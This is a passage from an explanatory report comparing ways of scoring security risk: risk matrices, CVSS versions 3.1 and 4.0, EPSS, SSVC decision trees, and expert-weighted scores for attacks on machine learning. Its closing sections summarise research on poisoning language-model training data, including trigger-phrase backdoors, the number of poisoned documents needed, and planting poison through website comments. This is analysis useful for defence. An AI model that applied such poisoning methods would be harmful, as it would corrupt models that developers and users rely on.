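This could matter for attacks, because harm and ease are probably negatively correlated among the attacks that are candidates for the top of a list. But a negative correlation alone does not make a matrix worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, with Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but the matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order. Every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low one.

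Producing an error required four artificial infections, generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but it rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 3 as low.

The real infections were easier to sort than Cox's risks because their calculated risks varied so widely, from about 0.003 to 90. The bands were logarithmic, with each frequency band covering about a tenfold range. In Cox's two-by-two example, all the low risks lie between 0.125 and 0.141. A matrix is most likely to rank risks wrongly when their expected losses are close, which is also when a wrong ranking adds least to the expected loss.

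However, the researchers assigned the severities by judgement, using round numbers from 10 for very low to 100,000 for very high. They used the same judgements to place the infections in the matrix, so the test could show only that the matrix agreed with the calculation, not that either matched the harm to patients.

### How bands and numbering change the ranking

Thomas and colleagues took a published example about drilling an oil well, with three possible accidents. The usual numbering gives 6 to the most likely or most costly band. Some companies number the bands the other way, so that 1 is worst and the lowest product is the most urgent. The losses below are the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues used, including an assumed $50 million for a blowout:

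| Accident | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

A blowout ranks last under the usual numbering and first under the reverse, although the accidents and bands are the same. Five of the 30 papers used the reverse numbering. Adding the ratings would avoid this particular problem, because reversing the numbers would then exactly reverse the list.

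The ranking also depends on where the bands begin and end. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability boundary at 1% and made each later boundary n times the one before, then varied n. With n = 2.15, the boundaries are at 1%, 2.15%, 4.6%, 9.9% and 21.4%. The well-control problem, at 10%, is just inside the second-highest band and ranks first, with a score of 25 against 24 for each of the others. With n = 2.25, the 9.9% boundary moves to 11.4%, so the well-control problem falls into a lower band and its score drops to 20. The loss of drilling fluid then ranks first with 24, and a blowout, which has the highest expected loss, ranks last with 18.

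No one would notice such a small change in the boundaries, and a company has no obvious reason to prefer either version. Gaps and overlaps between bands are easier to prevent, and lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) tell students to avoid them. The original drilling matrix had loss bands of $1–5 million and $2–20 million, so a $3 million loss fitted both.

### How people read the labels

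Many matrices have words instead of numbers on their axes. Hubbard and Evans (2010), in *Problems with Scoring Methods and Ordinal Scales in Risk Assessment*, argue against judgement-based scoring methods in general, partly because people understand such words differently. If one analyst takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, they can agree on the rating while disagreeing about the risk.

Defining the words does not ensure that people interpret them consistently. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and others in which participants gave "very likely" values from 43% to 99%, even though the guidelines defined it as a probability above 90%. Definitions also differ between organisations. One oil industry paper defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another defined it as more than once in ten years.

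Hancock and Volante asked people to put numbers on common probability phrases and on the labels used in questionnaires. People's answers varied widely, and the average values were not evenly spaced. So even if a group agreed on what each label meant, numbering the labels 1 to 5 would not make them an interval scale.

Raters may also avoid the ends of a scale. In Hubbard's study of information-technology projects, 75% of scores on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of probability ratings and 52% of consequence ratings in six oil industry papers were in the middle of the scale. The second figure is weak evidence, because they counted 2, 3 and 4 as the middle of a five-point scale, and an even spread would put 60% of ratings there.

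### The case for keeping matrices

The international risk standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths of risk matrices, and large differences between raters among their limitations. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices for starting discussions about what could go wrong and how well prepared an organisation is, as long as the colours don't determine the decision. Thomas and colleagues want to abolish matrices, but accept that using one may be better than doing nothing.

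*Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined how reliably matrices rank hazards in public leisure activities. As Vatanpour and colleagues report, Ball and Watt object to letting colours set priorities because the best use of money depends on much more than likelihood and consequence. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate matrix, since a cheap fix for a yellow risk can prevent more harm per dollar than an expensive fix for a red one.

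Lack of data is not a strong reason to use a risk matrix. A team assessing a new attack on an AI agent may have no record of past losses, but if it can place the attack in the 1–10% band, it has already estimated a probability. It could multiply that range by a range of losses, which would take little more time and avoid the arithmetic on ratings. Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) argue in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* that security experts can learn to give well-calibrated probabilities. A matrix with purely verbal labels avoids the need for numerical estimates, but people may interpret the labels differently.

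Another defence is that matrices are good for communication. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that practitioners in the audience made this point when Bratvold presented the oil industry findings in 2013, and that he replied that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation".

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested the claim in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). Participants compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short text. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.2 for people with only text. The difference was not statistically significant.

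The labels on the axes made a much bigger difference. Each level stood for a fivefold increase. In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5 and scored 7.6 on average, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and scored 10.4. Everyone had been told about the fivefold steps, but people seem to forget them when the labels rise by one. The experiments tested how well people understood one or two risks at a time, not whether matrices lead to better decisions. Still, they suggest that companies that keep their matrix could easily improve it by changing the labels.

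Colours can also distort choices. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* discusses work by Proto and colleagues on a "boundary-crossing effect", in which people value reducing a risk more if the reduction moves it into a cell of another colour. If a company draws its colour boundaries arbitrarily, this effect could lead it to spend money defending against attacks just above a boundary instead of those where the money would prevent the most harm.

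Logarithmic bands, which Levine proposed as a remedy for range compression, also make the arithmetic more defensible. Suppose each band on both axes covers a tenfold range, with likelihood bands ending at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and the loss bands unchanged. The sum of the ratings then roughly tracks the logarithm of expected loss. Attack P scores 4 + 5 = 9 and attack R scores 5 + 3 = 8, so P correctly ranks above R.

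If no band is open-ended, an attack that leads another by two points or more always has the higher expected loss. An attack that leads by one point can still have the lower expected loss, because two attacks with the same total can differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. The top likelihood band is also broad, as it includes both a 15% chance and a 95% chance.

A more ambitious fix starts from probabilities and uses the matrix only to present the result. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework of this kind for public hazard warnings. It derives warning levels from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity or impact and includes a consistent way to evaluate the warnings, which earlier matrix-based systems often lacked. A security team would have far fewer successful attacks to learn from than weather forecasters have storms to check their forecasts against.

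## Severity scores for software flaws: consistency and prediction

There is far more data on software flaws than on attacks on AI systems. Analysts have scored a great many flaws, and several organisations track which ones attackers use, so researchers can test whether the scores are consistent and predictive. Scores are consistent if people who rate the same flaw get the same result, and predictive if the highest-scoring flaws are the ones attackers go on to exploit. Consistent scores aren't necessarily predictive. For example, if a rule gave every flaw a 5, the scores would be perfectly consistent but couldn't show which flaws attackers will exploit.

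### How CVSS gets to 9.8

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), is a multi-criteria score. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight criteria by choosing a word for each. Four criteria cover how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, is whether the attack can affect anything beyond the security boundary of the flawed component.

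Each word stands for a number. When scope is unchanged, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

base score = impact + exploitability,

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no user action (0.85), and the impact on all three properties is high (0.56 each). Then

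exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

and the total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8.

The formula multiplies the exploitability factors together, so each obstacle lowers the exploitability score less when there are others. Requiring a user action lowers it by 1.05 points for the easiest attack but only 0.04 for the hardest. Each additional loss also adds less to the overall score. For the easiest attack, a high impact on one property gives a score of 7.5, on two 9.1, and on all three 9.8.

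But the formula adds impact to exploitability, which lets high impact make up for an attack that is barely feasible:

| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | CVSS score | Product of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest attack, high impact on all three properties | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Easiest attack, low impact on one property | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The hardest attack here needs physical access, administrator privileges, a user's help and favourable conditions outside the attacker's control. It still scores higher than the easy one, though multiplying impact by exploitability would rank it far lower. A flaw with zero impact scores zero, but exploitability has no equivalent rule because none of its values is zero.

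### Where the numbers came from

Members of FIRST's working group on CVSS judged a set of real flaws, labelling each one as a whole from low to critical. The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche then helped them fit a formula to the labels. No formula fitted perfectly, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band. Like some of the weights that Dawes studied, the CVSS weights are fitted, but to experts' views of severity rather than to any record of harm.

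This origin explains why the formula looks strange, with a term raised to the 15th power when scope changes. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) note that the specification never explains its constants, and test whether the formula at least matches its maintainers' opinions. Twelve members of the working group each sorted by severity 66 combinations of ratings, which cover 90% of the flaws in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The researchers merged the 12 orderings by a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that kept the merged order. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

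That is good evidence that the formula summarises its maintainers' views, although choosing the closest of many possible sets of scores makes the match look somewhat better than it is. On average, two experts disagreed with each other on 22.5% of pairs and put 14.4% of pairs in opposite orders. One expert, an outlier who had finished quickly, repeated the exercise and contradicted their earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs.

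### Version 4.0 replaces the formula

Version 4.0 has no such formula. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group built the new scores:

1. The group sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings, called vectors, into 270 sets.
2. Experts compared the sets with each other and judged which were more severe.
3. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players from their results, turned these judgements into a single order.
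4. Five members marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their choices.
5. The group spread the sets in each band over the scores available there, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical.
6. Small adjustments ensure that changing any rating changes the score by at least 0.1.

This removes most of the arithmetic on ordinal ratings. It also allows for interactions between criteria, because experts judged whole combinations. If they thought high impact hardly matters when an attack is nearly impossible, their ranking could reflect that, whereas adding the two parts cannot.

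The group also dropped the scope criterion, and analysts now rate harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. It split attack complexity in two, because the old criterion lowered the score equally whether an attacker had to defeat a security defence or retry until the timing was right.

Judgement now affects the scores through the way flaws are grouped. One of the six criteria for forming the sets combines the attacker's position, privileges and user action into three levels. Under the rule as coded in *CVSS::v4*, a software module that calculates the scores, the middle level includes a flaw that can be exploited from anywhere on the network but needs administrator privileges and a user's help. It also includes a flaw that needs local access to the machine but no privileges or help. If their other ratings match, the two flaws belong to the same set, so only the small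 adjustments, not the experts' ranking, separate them.

The band boundaries rest on input from five people in a group of more than 30. The scores also remain ordinal. FIRST kept the old bands so that "high" would still mean 7.0 to 8.9, but the bands differ in how many sets and available scores they contain, so a half-point gap does not represent a fixed difference in severity. Multiplying a version 4.0 score by a probability therefore still means doing arithmetic on ranks.

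### Whether raters agree

A formula or lookup table always gives the same score for the same ratings, so any inconsistency comes from the people who choose the ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people, who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, to rate four flaws each under version 3.1.

Raters disagreed most about scope. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", and the agreement coefficient stayed below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also split about 58% to 42% on whether a user must act when malicious code stored on a web page runs for every visitor. Under the official guidance, the user must act, because the victim has to open the page.

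Such disagreements can move a flaw into another severity band. If exploiting the 9.8 flaw above required a user to act, the flaw would score 8.8 (high) with scope unchanged and 9.6 (critical) with scope changed.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band. This is a share of people, and the share of ratings that changed is lower:

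| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Changed band |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 32 | 13 (41%) |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 11 (34%) |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| Missing protection on a browser cookie | 27 | 15 (56%) |

Overall, 51 of 118 ratings (43%) changed. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two ratings will change is 1 − 0.57², or about 68%, so the two figures agree.

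The study probably overstates how often ratings change in general. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose types of flaw and criteria that experienced raters had called difficult, and the participants were volunteers. The version number and the missing cookie protection are also not strictly vulnerabilities, since neither lets an attacker in. Excluding them makes little difference, though, because 25 of the 59 ratings of the other two flaws also changed.

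Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy, but participants who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate. About 30% had never read them. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and chose "physical" for the attacker's position to get it. Ratings made this way express an overall impression as a number, without using the criteria to assess the flaw.

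Professional scorers disagree too. NIST checks how often other organisations' ratings match its own, and its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025) reports that 266 of 320 ratings matched (83.1%), across 40 flaws. The 54 mismatches could involve anywhere from 7 to 39 of those flaws. For the security company Patchstack, 77.5% of ratings matched in January 2026. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack* (2026) includes a case where Patchstack rated the loss of confidentiality "none" and NIST rated it "high" because the description listed no limiting factors. The two organisations apparently disagreed about what to assume when a description omits such details, and reading it more carefully would not settle that.

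Version 4.0 may improve consistency by dropping the scope metric, but it also requires scorers to make finer distinctions. User action, for example, has three levels instead of two. The results for version 3.1 cannot show which effect is larger.

### Whether the score predicts exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST developed with academic researchers, is the natural comparison on this test. It uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), its inputs include the flaw's technical details, the time since publication and threat intelligence feeds, and its scores change daily.

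The developers of EPSS compare scores on two measures. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports both for December 2022, with each cut-off set at the best balance between them:

| Rule | Flaws flagged | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3, 9.7 or higher | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
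| EPSS version 1, 0.20 or higher | 2.9% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| EPSS version 2, 0.16 or higher | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3, 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Out of 100,000 flaws, a team following the CVSS rule would fix 13,700, of which attackers would exploit about 890. A team using EPSS version 3 would fix 3,500, of which attackers would exploit about 2,750. The table implies that attackers exploited roughly 3 to 4% of all flaws in the test period, so they exploited flaws with the highest CVSS scores only about twice as often as flaws chosen at random.

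EPSS has since had two new versions. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws every month. That is far more than the 1,363 VulnCheck counted among the new flaws of 2026, partly because attackers keep using old ones. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over version 4. The gap between EPSS and CVSS has therefore probably grown since the 2022 comparison.

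*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports much less favourable results for EPSS. It examines how EPSS had scored flaws before CISA added them to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Fewer than 20% had ever scored above 0.5, and 275 (22.4%) had no earlier score.

Part of this is unavoidable, because EPSS cannot score a flaw that attackers exploit before it is published. Excluding flaws without a score raises the share scoring above 0.5 to at most 26%. The cut-off of 0.5 is also strict. If attackers exploit 4% of flaws in a month, a flaw with a score of 0.2 is five times as likely as average to be exploited and may deserve an early fix. Because the score is a probability, a fairer test would check whether attackers exploited about a fifth of the flaws scored around 0.2.

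Still, the low scores point to a limit in EPSS's predictions. Attackers who exploit a flaw one month often exploit it again the next, and EPSS draws on threat intelligence, so some of its success may come from recognising attacks already under way. Predicting the first attack is harder, and it matters most to teams that want to patch before attacks begin. EPSS works well for sorting a backlog of older flaws, but a low score for a newly published flaw is weak evidence that attackers won't exploit it.

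The same study finds that 12 of 13 exploited flaws had CVSS scores above 7, while EPSS gave the exploited flaws low scores. This is not evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation better, because it also gives high scores to thousands of unexploited flaws, as the 6.5% efficiency shows.

### Severity as a defence

CVSS's best-known critics are Jonathan Spring and colleagues, some of them at CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Wunder and colleagues, these critics object that companies use the base score directly as a measure of risk, and that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring and colleagues add that the score ignores context and consequences for human life. For example, the same flaw can get the same base score in an infusion pump as in an office printer.

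Spring later co-wrote the NIST study with Mell. It found that the formula reproduces its maintainers' judgments of severity, which partly answers the complaint about justification. The study did not test whether those judgments are correct.

FIRST responds to the charge of misuse by saying that the base score measures severity and that people should not use it alone to assess risk. Users are supposed to add Threat metrics, which cover whether attackers have working exploit code, and Environmental metrics, which describe the users' own systems. Version 4.0 calls the base score alone CVSS-B and the score with both additions CVSS-BTE, which FIRST considers "much closer" to risk.

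On this view, comparing CVSS with EPSS is unfair because CVSS was not designed to predict exploitation. That is a reasonable defence of the base score as a description, but many people use CVSS for more than description. Of Wunder and colleagues' participants, 59% used it to set priorities and 56% used it in risk assessments, while only 55% used either of the optional scores at work.

The base score also partly reflects the likelihood of an attack. FIRST's specification for version 3.1 gives a higher score to flaws that can be exploited across a network, because more people could exploit them than could exploit flaws that require physical access to a device. That is a reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't affect how much harm a successful attack does.

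The optional metrics in version 3.1 also let a team adjust the score only slightly for what it learns about attackers. If nobody has working exploit code, the score falls by only 9%, so a 9.8 becomes 9.0 and stays critical. EPSS probabilities for two flaws with these scores could differ by a factor of 100. FIRST gave the Threat metrics more influence in version 4.0, where they can only lower the score from the worst case, which is the default if a team enters nothing.

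### A decision tree instead of weights

CERT/CC published its own alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in 2019. It replaces the score with a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and how much harm it could do to the organisation's mission and people's well-being. Each path through the tree ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next scheduled update. Organisations with different responsibilities can use different trees.

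Because someone assigns an action to every path, the questions can interact in ways that no weighted sum allows. Suppose a hospital wants to act at once on a flaw if

- attackers exploit it and the machine is exposed to the internet, or
- an attacker can automate the attack and it could injure a patient.

The rule requires immediate action when a flaw is both exploited and exposed, or when it is both automatable and able to injure patients. A flaw that meets any other pair of these conditions can wait. No weighted sum with a single threshold can reproduce this rule. If the weights are e (exploited), x (exposed), a (automatable) and p (patient injury), and the threshold for immediate action is t, then e + x ≥ t and a + p ≥ t, so the four weights must sum to at least 2t. But a flaw that is only exploited and automatable can wait, as can one that is only exposed and able to injure patients,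 so e + a < t and x + p < t. The same four weights would then have to sum to less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

The tree also avoids arithmetic on ordinal answers. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can trace the answers that led to it, which is much harder with a score such as 8.1.

However, the tree gives a coarser result. If 300 flaws end in "fix at once", the tree does not rank them, and a team that can fix 50 this week needs another way to choose. Adding questions would help, but eight yes-or-no questions already give 256 paths, each of which needs an action.

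A decision tree can also make it hard to see how much each question matters. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that SSVC's results for exploited flaws depended heavily on the answer about mission and well-being, and not on the fact that attackers were exploiting them. In a weighted sum, a team could see this imbalance from the weights, but with a tree it has to change one answer at a time and count how many paths lead to a different action. The team should know about the imbalance, though it might decide that it is right because an exploited flaw on an unimportant machine can often wait.

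Decision trees and numerical scores are more similar than they seem. CERT/CC has rewritten CVSS 4.0 as a series of decision tables that rate a flaw as low, medium, high or critical without giving it a numerical score. This loses only the ranking of flaws within each band, which in version 4.0 rests partly on differences so small that the experts disagreed about them.

### Scoring policy in late 2026

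CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use. Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, has adopted the version 4.0 calculator. In January 2026, NIST still used version 3.1 to check other organisations' ratings for the NVD. Scores of 8.7 and 8.8 from two sources may therefore come from different versions, which is why FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the ratings behind it too.

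The NVD typically supplies only base scores and leaves users to score the threat and environment. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research, with a deadline of 13 October. An AI system could rate flaws far faster than people and might give the same flaw the same rating every time. That would fix the inconsistency between raters, but a base score would still be a poor predictor of which flaws attackers will use.

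CISA has moved further from severity scores. It decided to end its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September 2026, after directing federal agencies to set priorities by real-world risk, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026). The four criteria in its deadline rule, described at the start, do not include a CVSS score.

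## Scoring attack techniques by expert comparison

CVSS is awkward to use on machine learning because it has no criteria for whether an attacker can alter a model's training data or see its confidence scores. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) works through the CVSS ratings for one machine learning flaw, and leaves open whether the result means that the flaw is especially bad or that CVSS doesn't suit it. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) built a counterpart to CVSS for attacks on machine learning, using AHP to get the weights from a panel of experts. This early attempt at a general scoring system has no entries for prompt injection or jailbreaks. Later researchers reused parts of it.

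### From questionnaire to score

The method has six steps:

1. Arrange the attributes of an attack in a hierarchy. The four top categories are the attacker model (the access and knowledge that the attack requires), impact, complexity (how much the target's design gets in the way) and performance (how well the attack works). The attacker model divides into access and knowledge, and each of these into data and model.
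2. Write a questionnaire that compares items on the same level in pairs. One question asks which is harder for an attacker to obtain, surrogate data (a dataset similar to the real one) or access to the target's sensors, and by how much. Comparing all 24 attributes in the published table directly would take 276 questions, and the hierarchy avoids most of them.
3. Calculate each expert's weights.
4. Check each expert's consistency ratio as the answers come in, and ask for changes if it exceeds 0.1.
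5. Measure agreement between the experts with a statistic called Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement.
6. Average the weights across the experts, and score each attack by a weighted average of the criteria that define it.

Eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity filled in the questionnaire. All their consistency ratios ended up below 0.1, and W was 0.75. These are the averaged weights:

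| Category | Weights of its attributes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Model file 0.144; predictions 0.040; queries that return confidence scores 0.039; labelled data 0.038; validation data 0.038; training data 0.037; raw data 0.025; queries that return only a decision 0.020; sensors 0.008; surrogate data 0.004 | 0.393 |
| Knowledge | Model 0.031; raw data 0.025; training data 0.022; hyperparameters (training settings) 0.014; algorithm 0.006; data properties 0.004; task 0.002 | 0.104 |
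| Impact | Information disclosure 0.081; tampering 0.066; denial of service 0.024 | 0.171 |
| Complexity | Trial of new models on live data 0.095; feature extraction 0.075; data validation 0.055; none of these 0.013 | 0.238 |

Access and knowledge together make up the attacker model, which has a weight of 0.497. The table omits performance, which would have a weight of about 0.09 if all the weights sum to 1.

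The attacks that came out as most severe need little more than the ability to query the model:

| Attack | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Black-box model extraction by queries | 8.0 |
| Black-box evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Black-box membership inference | 7.7 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Black-box poisoning | 6.3 to 6.8 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

Bitton and colleagues attribute the low scores for poisoning to the need to write to the training set.

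Some of the published scores look wrong. The text lists evasion through a substitute model trained on surrogate data among the most severe attacks, but the table gives it only 7.1. The same attack gets 7.6 if the attacker must know the real training data, which the experts considered harder to get. The two scores may have been swapped. The poisoning scores also look inconsistent, because black-box poisoning scores 0.5 higher when it causes denial of service as well as tampering, but white-box poisoning scores 5.6 either way.

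### What agreement and consistency measure

If m experts rank n items without ties, then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. Suppose two experts rank three capabilities A, B, C from hardest to easiest, and a third ranks them A, C, B. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, with an average of 6, so S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and W = 168/216, or 0.78. The average rank correlation between pairs of experts is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.71 for the eight experts. That is fairly close agreement, though some of it may come from easy questions. Few people would say that a company's model file is easier to obtain than a similar public dataset.

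W also uses only the order of the items. One expert might think the model file is twice as hard to obtain as the training data, and another that it is eight times as hard. If they rank all the items in the same order, W is 1, but their weights could give different attack scores.

More importantly, eight experts can agree and all be wrong, especially if they have read the same papers. The obvious check is to compare the ranking with a record of real attacks, but little was known about attacks on machine-learning systems outside the laboratory, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners. The limited evidence available suggests that the list of techniques was incomplete. All five of its evasion techniques use a model's gradients, estimates of them, or a substitute model, but the attackers described at the start, who got past a phishing detector by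 cropping and blurring images, used none of these.

The consistency ratios are weaker evidence still, because the experts had to revise their answers until they passed. Suppose an expert says that the model file is twice as hard to obtain as the training data, that the training data are three times as hard to obtain as query access, and that the model file and query access are equally hard to obtain. The consistency ratio is 0.32, so the expert must change something. Here are two changes that would work:

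| Change | Consistency ratio | Weight of query access |
|---|---|---|
| Model file against query access: 1 becomes 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Training data against query access: 3 becomes 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Both versions pass easily, but one gives query access more than twice the weight of the other. Asking the expert for a revision is reasonable, since they may have made a mistake. But the final ratio can't show whether the expert reconsidered or just changed the most convenient number. The ratios before revision and how much the weights changed would have been more informative.

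### Difficulty and harm in one score

The weights for the attacker model and complexity lower an attack's score because they measure how hard it is, while the weights for impact and performance raise it. Comparisons within a category make sense. For example, an expert can judge whether a model file is harder to get than a password-protected dataset. But at the top of the hierarchy, the expert has to compare the attacker model with impact, which means weighing difficulty against harm.

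That comparison needs stated ranges, as the section on weights explains. Access to the model file has a higher published weight (0.144) than information disclosure (0.081), but the disclosure could range from one customer's postcode to a hospital's entire records.

A weighted average also limits how much an obstacle can lower the score. White-box poisoning requires complete knowledge of the target and the ability to alter its training data, yet it scores 5.6, only 2.4 points below the most severe attack.

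The attacker model may have half the weight partly because it has 17 of the 24 attributes. AHP weights the categories separately, so a longer list doesn't automatically get more weight, and the splitting bias described earlier can't fully explain the result. But experts who have answered many detailed questions about access and knowledge could come to see them as the main issue. The attacker model would get 71% if all 24 attributes had equal weight and 25% if the four categories did, so its actual 50% is compatible with some bias of this kind, but also with a sincere view that access matters most. Asking a second panel to weight the four categories before seeing the attributes would help separate the two explanations.

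### Whether poisoning still belongs near the bottom

The low rank of poisoning depends on write access being hard to get. That is still plausible for a bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records. But developers train language models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to.

The hierarchy has a single attribute for access to training data, which does not distinguish reading from writing. Someone who posts comments on websites may be able to write to a future training set without being able to read it. The scoring may also count one obstacle several times. Bitton and colleagues list access to raw, training and labelled data as three requirements for poisoning, with a combined weight of 0.100 in their table, but a single break-in could give access to all three.

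Poisoning also turned out to require fewer documents than many researchers had assumed. Earlier studies had the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to see whether a trigger phrase would make them produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

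Producing gibberish is a modest harm, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Stealing data is a more complex behaviour, and a frontier model is much larger than the models tested. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German.

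An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of these pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

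0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting tools could attempt that many.

This probably understates the work required, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document result. In their own training tests, the smallest dose was 0.001% of all tokens, or about 520,000 tokens for the largest model. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly 10,000 comments, and placing them would take attempts on about 8 million pages.

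The poison was meant to make models favour one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. At that dose, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% without poison. The effect mostly disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, when the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Some developers have an AI system rewrite their training text. This rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where defences against bots might have blocked some comments.

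Besides attacks on pretraining, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers attacks on fine-tuning, on training from human feedback, and on the documents that an application retrieves to answer questions. A poisoned retrieved document does not have to get through a training filter, and later training cannot weaken it.

The original rank is therefore no longer a safe default. For models trained on web text, getting write access looks much easier than the panel assumed, although the harm shown so far is too limited to justify ranking every kind of poisoning at the top. The panel's reasoning may still be right for the bank's fraud detector. A single score for poisoning has to cover both cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* similarly notes that not all attacks apply to every form of deployment.

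### Chains of steps in an attack graph

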